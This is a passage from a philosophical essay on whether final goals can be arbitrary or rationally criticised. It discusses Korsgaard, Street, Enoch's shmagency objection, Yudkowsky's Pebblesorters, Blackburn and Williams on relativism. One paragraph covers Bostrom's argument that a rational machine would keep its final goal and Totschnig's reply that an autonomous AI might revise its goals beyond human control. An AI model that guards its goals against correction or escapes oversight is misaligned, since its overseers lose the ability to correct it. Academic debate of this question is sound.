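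This is the hardest step to accept. Korsgaard herself says that Wittgenstein's argument doesn't rule out a personal language, as long as other people could learn it. In the same way, there might be personal reasons that others could understand but needn't act on. A chess player can see why his opponent wants to save her queen, but this gives him no reason to let her. The example of the teacher and the student shows only that people can share reasons, not that they always must.

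A torturer can hear his victim's pleading as speech rather than noise, and Caligula may enjoy it because he understands it. If someone stronger tortured him, he would hate it and fight back, but he might not think his torturer was obliged to stop. Almost any real person would feel resentment, which is why asking "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" is so effective. An ideally coherent Caligula could answer that he wouldn't like it at all and still continue the torture.

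### What the argument would show about Caligula

Suppose that the argument works anyway. When Caligula decides that his desire to torture a woman is a reason to do it, he relies on his capacity to reflect on his desires and endorse them, so he must value that capacity. His victim has it too, and when she tells him to stop, she gives him a reason that he can't dismiss as merely hers. If he carries on, he contradicts a commitment that he needs in order to have any reasons, including his reasons for torturing her. Other people can then call him irrational as well as oppose him. Street's ideally coherent Caligula would be impossible, even if he came from another planet.

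Korsgaard bases this on the victim being someone who can make demands on us, whereas a realist might base it on the badness of pain. She thinks pain hurts because we are inclined to fight certain sensations, which is why lying down or taking a tranquilliser can help. She takes pain to be the perception of a reason, not a reason itself. She extends her argument to other animals, whose cries aren't mere noise either, so the same objection would apply to a Caligula who tortured only dogs.

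Most odd goals would be permissible. A man may devote himself to counting blades of grass if he doesn't wrong anyone by doing so. Kant's test applies to an action together with its purpose, not to the purpose alone, and Korsgaard explains this with an example from Plato. I may keep my own weapon because I want it. I may also refuse to return yours if you have gone mad and might hurt someone. But I may not refuse to return it just because I want it. My purpose in that case is the same as when I keep my own weapon, so the purpose can't be what is wrong. Presumably, reason would rule out a final goal only if there were no acceptable way to pursue it, as seems true of Caligula's.

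The goal of the man from Pisa would probably fail too, since he gives no weight to the humanity of anyone born elsewhere. The case of Parfit's altruist, who cares a little about people more than a mile away, is less clear. Korsgaard says almost nothing about which particular obligations we have, and she accepts that people have special ties.

Korsgaard also doesn't claim that moral obligations always outweigh others. A person's other identities still create obligations, and she gives no account of how to resolve conflicts between them. Even if Caligula has a reason to stop, showing that it is his strongest reason would take more argument.

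Caligula might also follow the whole argument and remain unmoved. Kant worried about something similar. Korsgaard (2024) explains in *How We Can Be Free* that he made two different attempts to ground the categorical imperative. He never doubted that it was a principle of practical reason, but he wondered how pure practical reason could motivate us. A Kantian can say that Caligula's failure to be moved is simply irrational. Williams would dismiss this as bluff unless the Kantian could show that the argument starts from something in Caligula's own motives. The claim that Caligula must value himself is supposed to provide that starting point.

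### Cohen's Mafioso

The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that practical identities can support the wrong obligations. In a commentary published in the book of Korsgaard's lectures, he describes an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and sees no point in relieving suffering or keeping promises for their own sake. When the code requires something hideous, the Mafioso may be tempted to back out, but he steels himself because he would no longer be the man he takes himself to be if he did. This fits Korsgaard's account of obligation, so the Mafioso seems to be obliged to do hideous things.

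In her reply to Cohen, Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso's obligation is in a sense real. But she argued that if he kept reflecting, he would find that he couldn't endorse being a Mafioso and that he has a deeper obligation to give it up. *Deep Reflection* defends her on similar grounds. It argues that Cohen overlooks how inadequate reflection explains immoral actions, as does Velleman, who thinks her view concedes too much to people like the Mafioso. *The Mafioso Case* (2009) goes further and claims that immoralists are not fully autonomous, because proper practical reflection requires them to relate to others as equals.

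These replies explain how a man can feel bound by a terrible code and still be making a mistake. But suppose the Mafioso has read Korsgaard, thought about her argument for years, and kept to his code. To say he hasn't reflected enough, we need to know independently that reflection leads to valuing humanity. If we define proper reflection to include treating others as equals, he doesn't reflect properly, but he can ask why he should reflect that way.

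The Mafioso is still an easier case for Korsgaard than Caligula is. He believes in honour and would presumably resent an associate who betrayed him. A critic can ask why he may expect loyalty when his victims may not expect anything from him. He may have an answer, but the question draws on things he already cares about.

Cohen also objects to the link between obligation and identity. Korsgaard says that violating one's most important identities is, for practical purposes, as bad as being dead or worse. But people often do what they think is wrong without losing their identity. A father who keeps losing his temper with his children may be ashamed of it, while his friends say it is just like him. The blogger Matthew Wang Downing suggests that the two sides mean different things by identity. Cohen means "a matter of loyalty and identification", while Kantians mean one's identity as a free and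 rational agent. This helps to answer the objection, since the father may be failing as a rational agent even though he is behaving like himself. However, the examples that made Korsgaard's account persuasive, such as the psychiatrist's, were about loyalty and identification.

### Whether valuing commits anyone to valuing humanity

Street agrees with Korsgaard that there are no reasons apart from the standpoint of someone who values things. But she denies that anything substantive follows from valuing as such, which puts step 4 of Korsgaard's argument in doubt.

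At that step, a person asks whether it really matters what human beings do. If Caligula asks this while keeping his own values, he can answer that their suffering matters because he enjoys it. If he first sets all his values aside, then on Street's view the question has no answer, but the lack of an answer doesn't take away his reasons. Either way, he doesn't have to accept that humanity is valuable.

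Korsgaard could reply that she is asking the gloomy composer only to notice what his values presuppose, not to set them aside. Street accepts that valuing has presuppositions, such as the requirement to take the necessary means to one's ends. But that requirement applies whatever someone values, whereas Korsgaard concludes that everyone must value a particular thing, their own humanity. For her argument to work in the same way, a person who didn't value his own humanity would have to fail to value anything. The composer, though, seems to value his symphonies. He works on them, minds when they go badly, and would give up a great deal to finish them.

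Kant's idea that a will can give itself its own law also comes up in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Nick Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine might want only to make paper clips. He and others also argue that a rational machine would keep its final goal, since changing it would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, answers that a machine with a general understanding of the world might well revise its goal. As it learned more, it would have to decide what the goal meant, for example whether something still counts as a paper clip when no paper is left. Totschnig argues that it would also understand that a goal is "irrelevant and moot" unless some value supports it, and would keep only goals it considered valid. The point about meaning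 seems right, but reinterpreting a goal is not the same as rejecting it. The point about validity depends on a claim that Humeans deny, that a final goal needs support from something else. A machine could understand the philosophical arguments about justifying goals and still want to make paper clips. Totschnig's conclusion is also weaker than Korsgaard's, because he doesn't predict that the machine would come to value humanity. He thinks the hope of controlling such a machine is as unfounded as the fear that it would make paper clips forever.

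### Whether anyone can decline to be an agent

The philosopher David Enoch raises a difficulty for every attempt to derive norms from what it is to be an agent. Suppose Korsgaard has shown that nobody counts as an agent without valuing humanity. Enoch imagines someone who replies that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever agency requires. Unless he has a reason to be an agent, it is hard to see why agency's norms should matter to him.

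Enoch compares agency to chess. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) describes someone playing chess in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing his rook may be the correct move, but he should leave. The rules of chess determine how he should play but can't give him a reason to keep playing.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency is inescapable in a way that chess isn't. People exercise agency when they play chess, and also when they quit to do something else. They exercise it even when they ask whether to go on being agents, because they are looking for reasons. Someone considering suicide, for example, is still weighing whether he has good enough reason to end his life. A shmagent who argues with us is also asking for reasons and giving them, so he isn't outside agency. Ferrero thinks that a creature indifferent to reasons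 that happened to make the same sounds would be no more of a challenge than a parrot taught to recite them.

Enoch suggests that the shmagent might instead take part half-heartedly, as a man with a gun to his head might move chess pieces without trying to win. But that man is pretending to play, and pretending is intentional. Ferrero concludes that nobody can merely pretend to be an agent, since anyone who pretends already is one. He concedes that this doesn't refute every sceptic, because it shows only that the shmagent can't take part in the argument, not that he would be wrong if he could.

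Silverstein thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word, because people escape agency every time they fall asleep. Leaving agency on purpose requires one last action, but that doesn't make agency inescapable. He also has to do something in his office in order to leave it, and he can still leave. Enoch had made a different point against the appeal to inescapability. If a man is falling from a great height and can't stop, this doesn't show that he has any reason to fall.

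Silverstein's own defence separates the question of whether an agent should stop being one from the question of whether a non-agent should become one. People face the first question when they consider taking a nap or having a general anaesthetic. The norms of agency can settle it, sometimes in favour of stopping. If all action aimed at pleasure, for example, someone might have reason under those norms to stop thinking about what to do and fall asleep. But a non-agent can't act for reasons, so Silverstein thinks it has no reason to become an agent, just as a sleeping man has no reason to wake up. On this view, the norms of agency can settle every question about reasons.

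Leffler (2019), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, objects that the appeal to inescapability ignores shmagents who are already outside agency when they consider whether to be agents. Ferrero and Silverstein would deny that a being can consider this from outside, because weighing reasons is what makes someone an agent. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the whole question matters less than it seems to, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This seems plausible. A chess player needs a reason to play because he has other reasons that might count against playing, but if all reasons came from agency, no outside reason could count against being an agent.

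Winning this dispute would not be enough for Korsgaard, who also needs to show that agents must value other people. By agency, Ferrero means only the ability to act on reasons and to ask for and give them, and he leaves open whether any substantive norms follow from it. Velleman thinks that action aims at making sense to oneself. Caligula fits both accounts. He weighs one torture against another, can explain his choice to anyone who asks, and makes sense to himself. He doesn't want to be a shmagent or need a reason to be an agent, but he can still ask why being an agent should require him to value anyone else. Korsgaard's answer depends on her claim that reasons are as public as the meanings of words.

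## The view that arbitrariness is judged by one's own standards

In a series of blog posts in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued that to call a goal arbitrary is already to judge it by some standard, so there is no neutral position from which all goals are arbitrary. Korsgaard hoped to find something in Caligula that would count against him whatever he wanted. If she failed, perhaps nothing outside the points of view of Caligula and his victims can settle the dispute between them, but by Yudkowsky's argument it doesn't follow that his goals and theirs are equally arbitrary.

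### A justification that is expected and missing

Yudkowsky thinks that something strikes people as arbitrary when they expect it to come with a justification and can't find one. If someone says that the chance of finding life on Mars is less than 1 per cent, this doesn't sound odd, but 6.203 × 10⁻²³ sounds arbitrary, because he would need special information to be so precise and he hasn't mentioned any.

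This is close to the sense of "arbitrary" in which a goal is ungrounded, but it adds that we expect the goal to have a reason. The woman who likes to hear rain on the roof can't say why it matters, but few people would expect her to. Her goal is ungrounded without seeming arbitrary, and the same may be true of the wish to escape agony. So if Yudkowsky is right about what "arbitrary" means, not every final goal is arbitrary, even if every chain of reasons ends somewhere.

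But people differ in what they expect a reason for. Someone who demands a reason for everything will find every goal arbitrary. The man from Pisa presumably sees no need to justify caring about people born near the tower, so his goal won't seem arbitrary to him. Yudkowsky accepts this, and thinks that minds built differently would call different things arbitrary, and that each of us uses the word according to only one of those standards.

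Yudkowsky also gives a rough first account of justification. One thought justifies another, for a particular mind, if adding the first would lead that mind to accept the second, or to believe or want it more strongly. This definition is too broad. A catchy tune may make someone want lemonade, but Yudkowsky wouldn't call the tune a justification for buying it. He thinks people have to use their own standards to decide which influences count as justifications. If they ask whether those standards are themselves justified, they have to use the same standards to answer.

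### The Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. The Pebblesorters can't say what makes a heap correct. The reader can work out that they like heaps with a prime number of pebbles.

Three thousand years ago, a great leader of the Pebblesorters declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Educated Pebblesorters later came to feel that 91 was wrong, and they scattered even his original heap of gemstones. Later still, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. His argument was sound because 19 × 103 = 1,957, and 91 was wrong for the same reason, since 7 × 13 = 91.

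Some cynical Pebblesorters, the Heap Relativists, say that opinions about heaps merely change with fashion. They are wrong about 91, which was never prime, but right to warn that an artificial intelligence might prefer heaps of 8. The other Pebblesorters find this absurd, because they assume that any sufficiently intelligent mind would see which heaps are correct.

Suppose a Pebblesorter and a human find a heap of 38 pebbles. The Pebblesorter divides it into two heaps of 19 and explains that 19 is correct and 38 is not. The human can check that 38 is 2 × 19 and that 19 is prime, but knowing this doesn't make him want to move a pebble. He thinks such an act should have some point and can't find one, while the Pebblesorter thinks that 19 being prime is all the justification anyone could need.

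Yudkowsky adds a "p" to the Pebblesorters' words to keep them separate from ours. Dividing the heap is p-right, while music is p-pointless because it doesn't help anyone to sort pebbles. He thinks that "right" and "p-right" refer to different properties, as "heavy" and "square" do. Both species could therefore accept all of the following:

- Dividing the heap is arbitrary, and there is no reason to do it.
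- Dividing the heap is not p-arbitrary, and there is every p-reason to do it.
- Caring about happiness is right, and caring about heaps is p-right.

Since they could agree on all this, Yudkowsky says they don't disagree about what is right. He sides with the humans because, he says, their perspective is right, not because it is human. When a reader took him to mean that "good" is just a name for whatever humans do, he answered with a list of things that are good, including people's happiness and their freedom to control their own lives. On this view, if a disease made everyone love cruelty, cruelty would not become good, and people would have stopped caring about what is good.

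Yudkowsky makes a similar point about fairness. Five people find a pie in the woods, and one of them, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have all of it, whatever the others say. Yudkowsky argues that equal shares can still be fairer than Dennis's proposal, even though not everyone accepts them. "Fair" can't just mean whatever everyone can be persuaded to call fair, he says, because there would then be nothing in particular to persuade them of. So a standard can have a definite meaning even if it doesn't persuade everyone, and by that standard Dennis's proposal is unfair.

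### Disagreement between people who share a standard

The two countries that fought over 1,957 did disagree, because both cared about the same property, although neither could define it. Yudkowsky thinks most moral arguments between humans are like this. Richard Chappell doubted that Yudkowsky could explain such disagreements. If Bob calls abortion wrong and means only that his own standards prohibit it, it is hard to see how Sally could contradict him.

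Yudkowsky answers that a person can be mistaken about what his own standards imply. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or he may still be influenced by a religious upbringing that he no longer considers a good guide. Sally can point out such errors, and if she and Bob share a standard, they are talking about the same thing.

That is a large assumption. If Sally and Bob's standards still differed after they had corrected every error, they would be in the same position as the human and the Pebblesorter. Yudkowsky advises people to be very slow to conclude that another person's standards differ from theirs in this way, though the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has extended the worry to other humans. Yudkowsky suggests that even a psychopath shares our standard if he would choose, when fully informed, to take a pill that made him care about others. But Yudkowsky is predicting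 what psychopaths would choose, and he admits that some of them might refuse.

### Blackburn and Dworkin

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn had already reached a similar view by another route. He is an expressivist, so he thinks moral judgments express attitudes such as disapproval rather than describe a special kind of fact. He also defends *quasi-realism*, the project of showing that an expressivist can say most of what a realist says and mean it, including that cruelty would be wrong even if nobody disapproved of it.

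Most people think that kicking dogs for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Blackburn explains that when we imagine such a world, we judge it by the attitudes we actually have, and we condemn it. The claim that cruelty would be wrong whatever we thought is therefore a moral claim, made from within our own values. He can also call the claim true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Disagreement* explains that on some "minimalist" accounts, to call a sentence true is just to affirm it.

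*Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence* (2022) objects that most people take this independence to be a claim about the nature of morality, not a moral claim. If Blackburn is right, most philosophers who study the subject have made an obvious mistake, and he owes an explanation of why they can't see it. This seems to be a difficulty. A student who asks whether the wrongness of cruelty depends on our attitudes usually wants to know what wrongness is, and will feel that Blackburn has changed the subject if he tells her how much he deplores kicking dogs.

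Yudkowsky is not an expressivist, since he thinks that "right" refers to a property. This makes him similar to reductive realists, who hold that facts about what is right are facts of some more ordinary kind. Critics often object that reductive realism makes both sides of a moral dispute correct. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists can reply in the same way quasi-realists do, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If so, it may not matter much here whether "arbitrary" describes a goal or expresses an attitude to it, since the speaker relies on his own standards either way.

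The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, attacks the idea of a neutral position. He objects to "external" sceptics, who argue "from premises that are not themselves evaluative" (quoted in Otsuka's 1996 commentary). Such a sceptic might say that nothing is wrong because physics has found no moral particles. Dworkin replies that if nothing is wrong, then torturing a baby isn't wrong, and this is a moral claim that needs a moral argument. He doesn't object to people who are sceptical about part of morality on moral grounds, as when someone says that no sexual act is wrong in itself because only harm is wrong.

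The same reasoning applies to the claim that all goals are arbitrary. If it means that no goal is more worth having than any other, it is an evaluation, and someone who makes it must defend it with other evaluations. If it means only that goals have causes, or that no argument would persuade every agent, it may be true, but by itself it gives no reason to reject any goal.

Dworkin's argument may prove too much. Someone who says that all horoscopes are false because the planets don't influence careers is not making a rival horoscope. Similarly, an external sceptic could deny that anything is wrong without adding that everything is permissible, if "permissible" is one more moral verdict that he rejects. It seems safe to conclude only that he can't move from his denial to advice about which goals to pursue without making some evaluation.

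### The argument with the words swapped

Yudkowsky dismisses the complaint that human morality is p-arbitrary, meaning arbitrary by the Pebblesorters' standards, because p-arbitrariness is itself arbitrary. Several of his readers noticed that a Pebblesorter could write the same essay. He would grant that heap-sorting may be arbitrary, but dismiss the complaint because arbitrariness is itself p-arbitrary. Each step of his argument would be as good as Yudkowsky's. One reader concluded that the view was relativism, whatever Yudkowsky called it.

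Another reader defended Yudkowsky, arguing that it is odd to call him a relativist about morality for admitting that Pebblesorters care about prime numbers instead, since we don't call someone a relativist about prime numbers for admitting that humans care about morality. On Yudkowsky's view, happiness is good no matter who judges it, just as a heap of 13 pebbles is prime no matter who looks at it.

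A critic replied that, by this defence, nothing would be relative. Suppose that a spaceship's journey takes five years as measured on Earth and one year as measured on board. Physicists say that the time taken is relative to the observer. But we could decide that "time" means time as it passes on Earth, and that the passengers measure something else, "s-time". It would then be an objective fact that the journey took five years, and the passengers would agree that it took one s-year. Redefining "time" in this way would not change the physics or refute Einstein.

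The comparison is fair, and it shows that the dispute over the word "relativist" has little substance. Yudkowsky agrees that a Pebblesorter could make the same argument for its own values. He was writing for humans who feel that their values lose their authority if another mind could reject them, not trying to convert Pebblesorters. A person who keeps judging by his own standards has no reason to think his values lose their authority in this way. The swapped essay doesn't give him a reason either, because it only describes what would be p-right.

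But the symmetry limits what he can claim. When he says that humans are better than Pebblesorters, he means it, and by his standard it is true. Someone who asks whether to use that standard learns only that it is right when judged by itself, just as the Pebblesorters' standard is p-right when judged by theirs.

A reader, komponisto, complained that morality is supposed to arbitrate between groups with different interests, and that if each species just follows its own standard, the better-armed one will win. Another reader answered that human morality applies to how humans treat Pebblesorters, and probably forbids destroying or reprogramming them. The Pebblesorters' morality might well allow them to reprogram humans. So the two species need not behave alike, and the human standard is more than tribal loyalty. It still can't arbitrate in komponisto's sense, because the Pebblesorters would have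 no p-reason to accept its rulings.

### Street's objection to quasi-realism

In *Mind-Independence Without the Mystery* (2011), Street argues that quasi-realists can't both talk like realists and avoid realists' problems. She imagines two people with different moral standards, Ann and Ben. Ben thinks kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Ann doesn't, but she thinks something else would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. So they agree that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone believes, and Blackburn agrees too.

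Street then asks how we could know these truths. Evolution shaped our values by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce. If that process had nothing to do with the independent truths, our values are probably far from them, and making them more consistent won't help, since a consistent set of values can be thoroughly mistaken.

Blackburn replies that Street has read far too much into what Ann and Ben agree about. Each of them imagines having different attitudes and judges the imagined case by the attitudes they have now. This doesn't commit them to truths that humans might be entirely unable to know. Blackburn is almost certain that happiness is better than misery. He supposes evolution led him to think so, and concludes that in this case it led him to something true.

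Street replies that the evolutionary explanation of our eyesight gives us some reason to trust it, but the explanation of our values gives us no similar reason to trust them. People evolved to notice logs because it hurts to trip over them, and this explanation depends on there being logs. People evolved to value survival because those who did left more descendants, which would be true whether or not survival was valuable. Blackburn objects that we should instead start with values we are confident of, such as sympathy and fairness, and ask how evolution could have led us to them.

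He also thinks Street's objection would defeat her own theory. She allows that people can be wrong about their reasons, so she too must say that some things would be wrong even if we thought otherwise. But she has a reply that he can't use. On her theory, people who are wrong about their reasons are wrong about what follows from their own values, so it is no coincidence that our values and the truth about our reasons are connected.

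Blackburn seems right that "wrong even if we approved" needn't mean "wrong in a way that nobody could ever discover". But a Pebblesorter could defend himself in the same way. He is almost certain that a heap of 13 is correct, he supposes that evolution taught him this, and he is p-grateful. Blackburn's reply lets a person keep his confidence in his own values, but it doesn't show that he was luckier than the Pebblesorters, except by a standard that already favours him. Realists wanted more than this, and Street's argument is effective against a quasi-realist who promises them more.

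### Moral Twin Earth

Yudkowsky's claim that the two species don't disagree is harder to accept. One reader asked whether a mediator could end a war between them over the galaxy by explaining that the humans are following "ought" and the Pebblesorters "p-ought". Both sides would accept the explanation and go on fighting.

The American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons sharpen the difficulty with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, which builds on an older one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On Putnam's Twin Earth, the clear liquid in the rivers is a chemical other than H₂O, but the inhabitants call it "water". When an Earth visitor says that water is H₂O and a local says that it isn't, they don't disagree, because they are talking about different liquids, and they would stop arguing once they realised this.

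On Moral Twin Earth, the inhabitants use the word "right" much as we do. They argue about what is right and usually act on their conclusions. But suppose that, when we think clearly, we apply the word to actions that have the best consequences, while they apply it to actions that fulfil certain duties, perhaps because they feel guilt more easily than we do and sympathy less. If a word refers to whatever property guides its use, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets. If a visitor from Earth said it was right to break a promise to help more people, and a local said it was wrong, both would be speaking the truth.

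Horgan and Timmons think almost everyone will say that these two disagree. This seems correct, partly because we already say it about people on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* includes among its examples disputes over what makes an action right between Kantians and utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences. It would be strange if the same dispute stopped being a disagreement because one party came from another planet.

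The intuition is weaker for the Pebblesorters, whose talk of heaps doesn't sound much like ethics. But "correct" has the same role in their lives as "right" has in ours. They organise their economy around correct heaps and go to war over them. If we translated their word by its role, we would translate it as "right", and would have to say that they are wrong about what is right. Yudkowsky translates it by the property it picks out, as "p-right", so on his translation they don't disagree with us. It isn't obvious that his translation is better.

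### Disagreement in attitude

In the 1930s and 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished two kinds of disagreement. Two people disagree in *belief* when they can't both be right, as when two doctors give different causes for the same illness. They disagree in *attitude* when they have opposed attitudes to the same thing, can't both be satisfied, and at least one of them has a motive to change or question the other's attitude. For example, two friends who want to dine together may agree about a restaurant's food, prices and noise but still disagree about whether to go there.

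Suppose a human wants to use the 38 pebbles for a garden path, and the Pebblesorter wants two heaps of 19. They can agree that the path is right and that the heaps are p-right. But they still want incompatible things done with the same pebbles, and each would be glad to change the other's mind, which is enough for a disagreement in attitude. The mediator fails because he corrects a confusion about words, when the two sides are fighting over what to do with the pebbles.

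In *Hot Air Doesn't Disagree*, Yudkowsky worries about seeing disagreement everywhere. A reader, Tim Tyler, had said that a fox and a rabbit disagree about whether the fox should eat the rabbit. Yudkowsky answers that we might as well say hot air disagrees with us because it rises and we fall, since neither animal has arguments that could change a person's mind about what to do. Tyler replies that he is interested in agents with different goals, who may agree about the facts and still disagree over how to share resources, and that two alien races would be a better example.

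Stevenson's distinction lets us accept most of what they both say. A fox doesn't want to change the rabbit's attitude to being eaten, so the two conflict without disagreeing. Humans and Pebblesorters can argue, threaten and make offers. Stevenson thought that many disagreements in attitude depend on disagreements in belief, which people can settle by finding out the facts. But when a conflict doesn't depend on a disagreement in belief, evidence won't end it. The human could only try to make the Pebblesorter feel differently, or find him other pebbles to sort instead.

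### What this adds to the Humean answer

The forum opponent said he would oppose the man from Pisa because their goals conflicted. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view would say he opposes the man because the man's goal is arbitrary and wrong. He explains this charge by appealing to his own standards, although it sounds stronger than the forum opponent's reason, and he agrees that a consistent agent with other standards could know all the facts and be unmoved.

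Yudkowsky's Pebblesorter has a goal that is arbitrary by human standards, but can't be rationally criticized for having it. So Yudkowsky, like a Humean, has to deny that arbitrariness is enough to reject a goal. He also denies that every final goal is arbitrary. A Humean could agree, since Hume said that no goal is contrary to reason, not that all goals are arbitrary.

This view is therefore the Humean one, that a final goal can't be irrational, expressed in moral language. The moral language makes some difference, because a Humean who says only "I prefer happiness" may start to feel that his preference is a quirk, like a taste for lemonade. He describes his concern more accurately if he says that happiness is good and would be good even if he stopped caring about it, because he wants people to be happy, not just to have his preferences satisfied.

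The view also explains when it is worth arguing with the man from Pisa. If he shares the critic's standards but has misunderstood what they imply, his goal is mistaken by his own standards, and the critic may be able to show him this. If he doesn't share them, he can agree that his goal is arbitrary in the critic's sense and still vote to close the hospitals.

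## The view that if all goals are arbitrary, none may be opposed

The man from Pisa could also stop defending his goal and attack his critic's. Suppose she is a doctor in Milan, and he is campaigning to close her hospital and spend the money on people born near the tower. He admits he has no further reason to care only about them, but he says she has no further reason to care about everyone, so she has no right to stop him.

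This is a levelling argument, and in some disputes most people accept something like it. Two sisters both want their late mother's piano, and the will doesn't mention it. If one of them moves it to her house overnight and explains that she wants it, the other can fairly reply that she wants it too. A leveller thinks that every conflict between final goals is like this once people's reasons have run out:

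1. Every final goal is ungrounded.
2. So when two people's final goals conflict, neither person can support his own with anything the other couldn't match.
3. In that case, neither may act against the other's goal.
4. So nobody may oppose anyone else's final goals.

Realists about reasons reject step 1. Street would question step 2, because the doctor may have many other values that support her goal. The leveller can answer that he means neutral backing, which is support that doesn't depend on what anyone already values. Humeans agree that no final goal has neutral backing, so they need a different reply.

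### The missing premise

If no goal has a neutral justification, the doctor can't claim one for hers. But to conclude that she may not defend her hospital, one must also assume that a person may act on a goal against others only if the goal has a neutral justification.

The piano example makes this premise look more obvious than it is. The sisters presumably both accept that a mother's children have equal claims to what she leaves, and this shared rule makes it unfair for one of them to take the piano. The doctor and the man from Pisa share no such rule.

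If nothing has neutral backing, neither does the premise, so the doctor can ask why she should accept it. The leveller may say that it is fair or would prevent a lot of fighting, but then he is relying on his own concern for fairness or peace, which by his account is no better supported than her concern for her patients. If he tries to make her give way, he is acting on an unbacked goal against someone else's, which his premise rules out.

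The premise is not self-contradictory. A man could adopt it as a rule for his own life and never oppose anybody. But he would have no argument against a neighbour who didn't adopt it, and he couldn't restrain that neighbour without breaking his own rule.

The leveller might reply that his premise is a limit on how people may pursue their goals, not a goal itself. This doesn't seem to help, because if a limit can be acceptable without neutral justification, he needs to explain why a goal can't be.

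Or he might say that interfering with people requires a justification and leaving them alone doesn't. Many people find this plausible, but they are usually thinking of cases where doing nothing hurts no one. If the doctor does nothing, the hospital closes and her patients die. He would need to explain why letting them die requires less justification than disappointing the man.

The premise also forbids far more than the leveller probably intends. Two people who apply for the same job oppose each other's goals, so if opposing a goal requires neutral backing, neither may apply without it. The man from Pisa may not campaign against the hospital either, since the doctor wants it open. The leveller could limit his premise to force and fraud, which would make it much more sensible. But people usually defend that rule by appealing to the value of freedom or the harm that force does, and he says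 nobody may impose such values.

### Vulgar relativism

Relativists about morality often make the same mistake on behalf of whole societies. Williams, in *Interlude*, a chapter of his book *Morality* (1972), discusses a view he calls vulgar relativism, which consists of three claims:

1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. "Right for a given society" means that a practice helps the society to function or survive.
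3. Therefore, it is wrong for people in one society to condemn the values of another or to interfere with them.

Williams notes that the view was popular with liberal British administrators in West Africa and may have done some good there. But he considers it "possibly the most absurd view" in the history of moral philosophy, because the third claim uses "wrong" in a sense that the first claim excludes. The third claim is about how every society should treat the others, not about what is wrong for a particular society.

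Williams thinks a small change of wording hides this. A relativist begins by saying that human sacrifice was right *for* the Ashanti, a people in what is now Ghana. This becomes the claim that it was right *among* the Ashanti, and then that human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right, so the British had no business interfering. The first claim allows the relativist to say at most that not interfering was right for British society, in the sense of useful to it. The relativist did not mean this, and Williams doubts that it was true.

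The second claim has a separate problem, which is that its truth depends on how "society" is defined. A society defined as a group with certain values can't, by definition, survive losing them, but one defined as a group of people and their descendants usually can. Williams says that some Welsh nationalists talked as though forgetting Welsh would literally kill people. He accepts that there are serious claims between these extremes, such as that people who lose their institutions may live on in a hopeless condition. Anyone deciding whether to interfere should consider that possibility, but it doesn't settle the decision.

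A relativist could save the first claim by dropping the third. He would then say that societies differ about what is right, including how to treat outsiders. Only some societies would be tolerant by their own standards. This position is consistent, but it no longer supports tolerance in general. Williams thinks the central confusion of relativism is trying to derive a nonrelative principle about how societies should treat each other from the fact that they disagree.

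The American Anthropological Association ran into this difficulty in its 1947 statement on human rights. With Nazi Germany a recent memory, the association asked for respect for other cultures but also wanted people to be able to restrain discrimination and conquest. The anthropologist Julian Steward complained the following year that this exception undid the rule, and that his colleagues had to choose between tolerating everything and fighting intolerance wherever they found it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) adds that if outsiders may use their own values to decide whether to call on Germans to reject Nazism, it is unclear why they may not use them to decide whether to intervene more directly.

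In the next year's notes, Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), the lecturer suggests that relativists really need nihilism, the view that no moral code is true. He thinks only nihilism yields something like the conclusion about tolerance they were hoping for, though it yields only half of that conclusion. If no moral code is true, nobody can truly say either that the Ashanti were wrong to sacrifice people or that the British would have been wrong to stop them.

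Williams also questions whether tolerance would always be the respectful response. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, reported that they were horrified when they came upon the Aztecs' sacrificial temples. Williams thinks it would be absurd to dismiss this reaction as parochial, since it showed that the soldiers saw the Indians as human beings, which their conduct did not always show. The objection that the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico is already a moral judgment that isn't relative to any society, and it leaves open what they should have done once they were there. Williams compares them to a burglar who comes across the homeowner trying to murder somebody. It would be odd to say that the burglar must not interfere because he is trespassing.

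One can accept all this and still favour tolerance. Williams agrees that people have often interfered without understanding what they saw, and with more brutality than they were trying to stop. He also accepts that a traveller may rightly come to see some of his own reactions as provincial. These are good reasons to be careful, but they come from caring about the people affected.

Someone can believe that there are no objective moral truths and still favour tolerance as a value of their own. One example is *The Life-Goals Framework*, an essay by an anti-realist, which defines a life goal as what matters to a person by their own lights. Its author leans heavily towards always respecting other people's life goals, but he has doubts about someone who has never considered the alternatives, especially if the goal makes them or others miserable. He also warns that people who feel justified in overriding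 others' life goals can become extremists. He presents this tolerance as his own stance, so the objection to the levelling argument doesn't apply to it. However, it also doesn't give the man from Pisa a reason to share it.

### Whether to stop caring

A leveller may instead conclude that if nothing supports his own goals, perhaps he should give them up. The argument again lacks a premise, that one should care about something only if the concern has neutral backing. Someone who tried to live by this premise would still have one concern without such backing, the desire to avoid unbacked concerns. If a mother loves her daughter and also wants her attitudes to be well supported, and she has to give up one of the two, it is hard to see why she should give up her love for her daughter.

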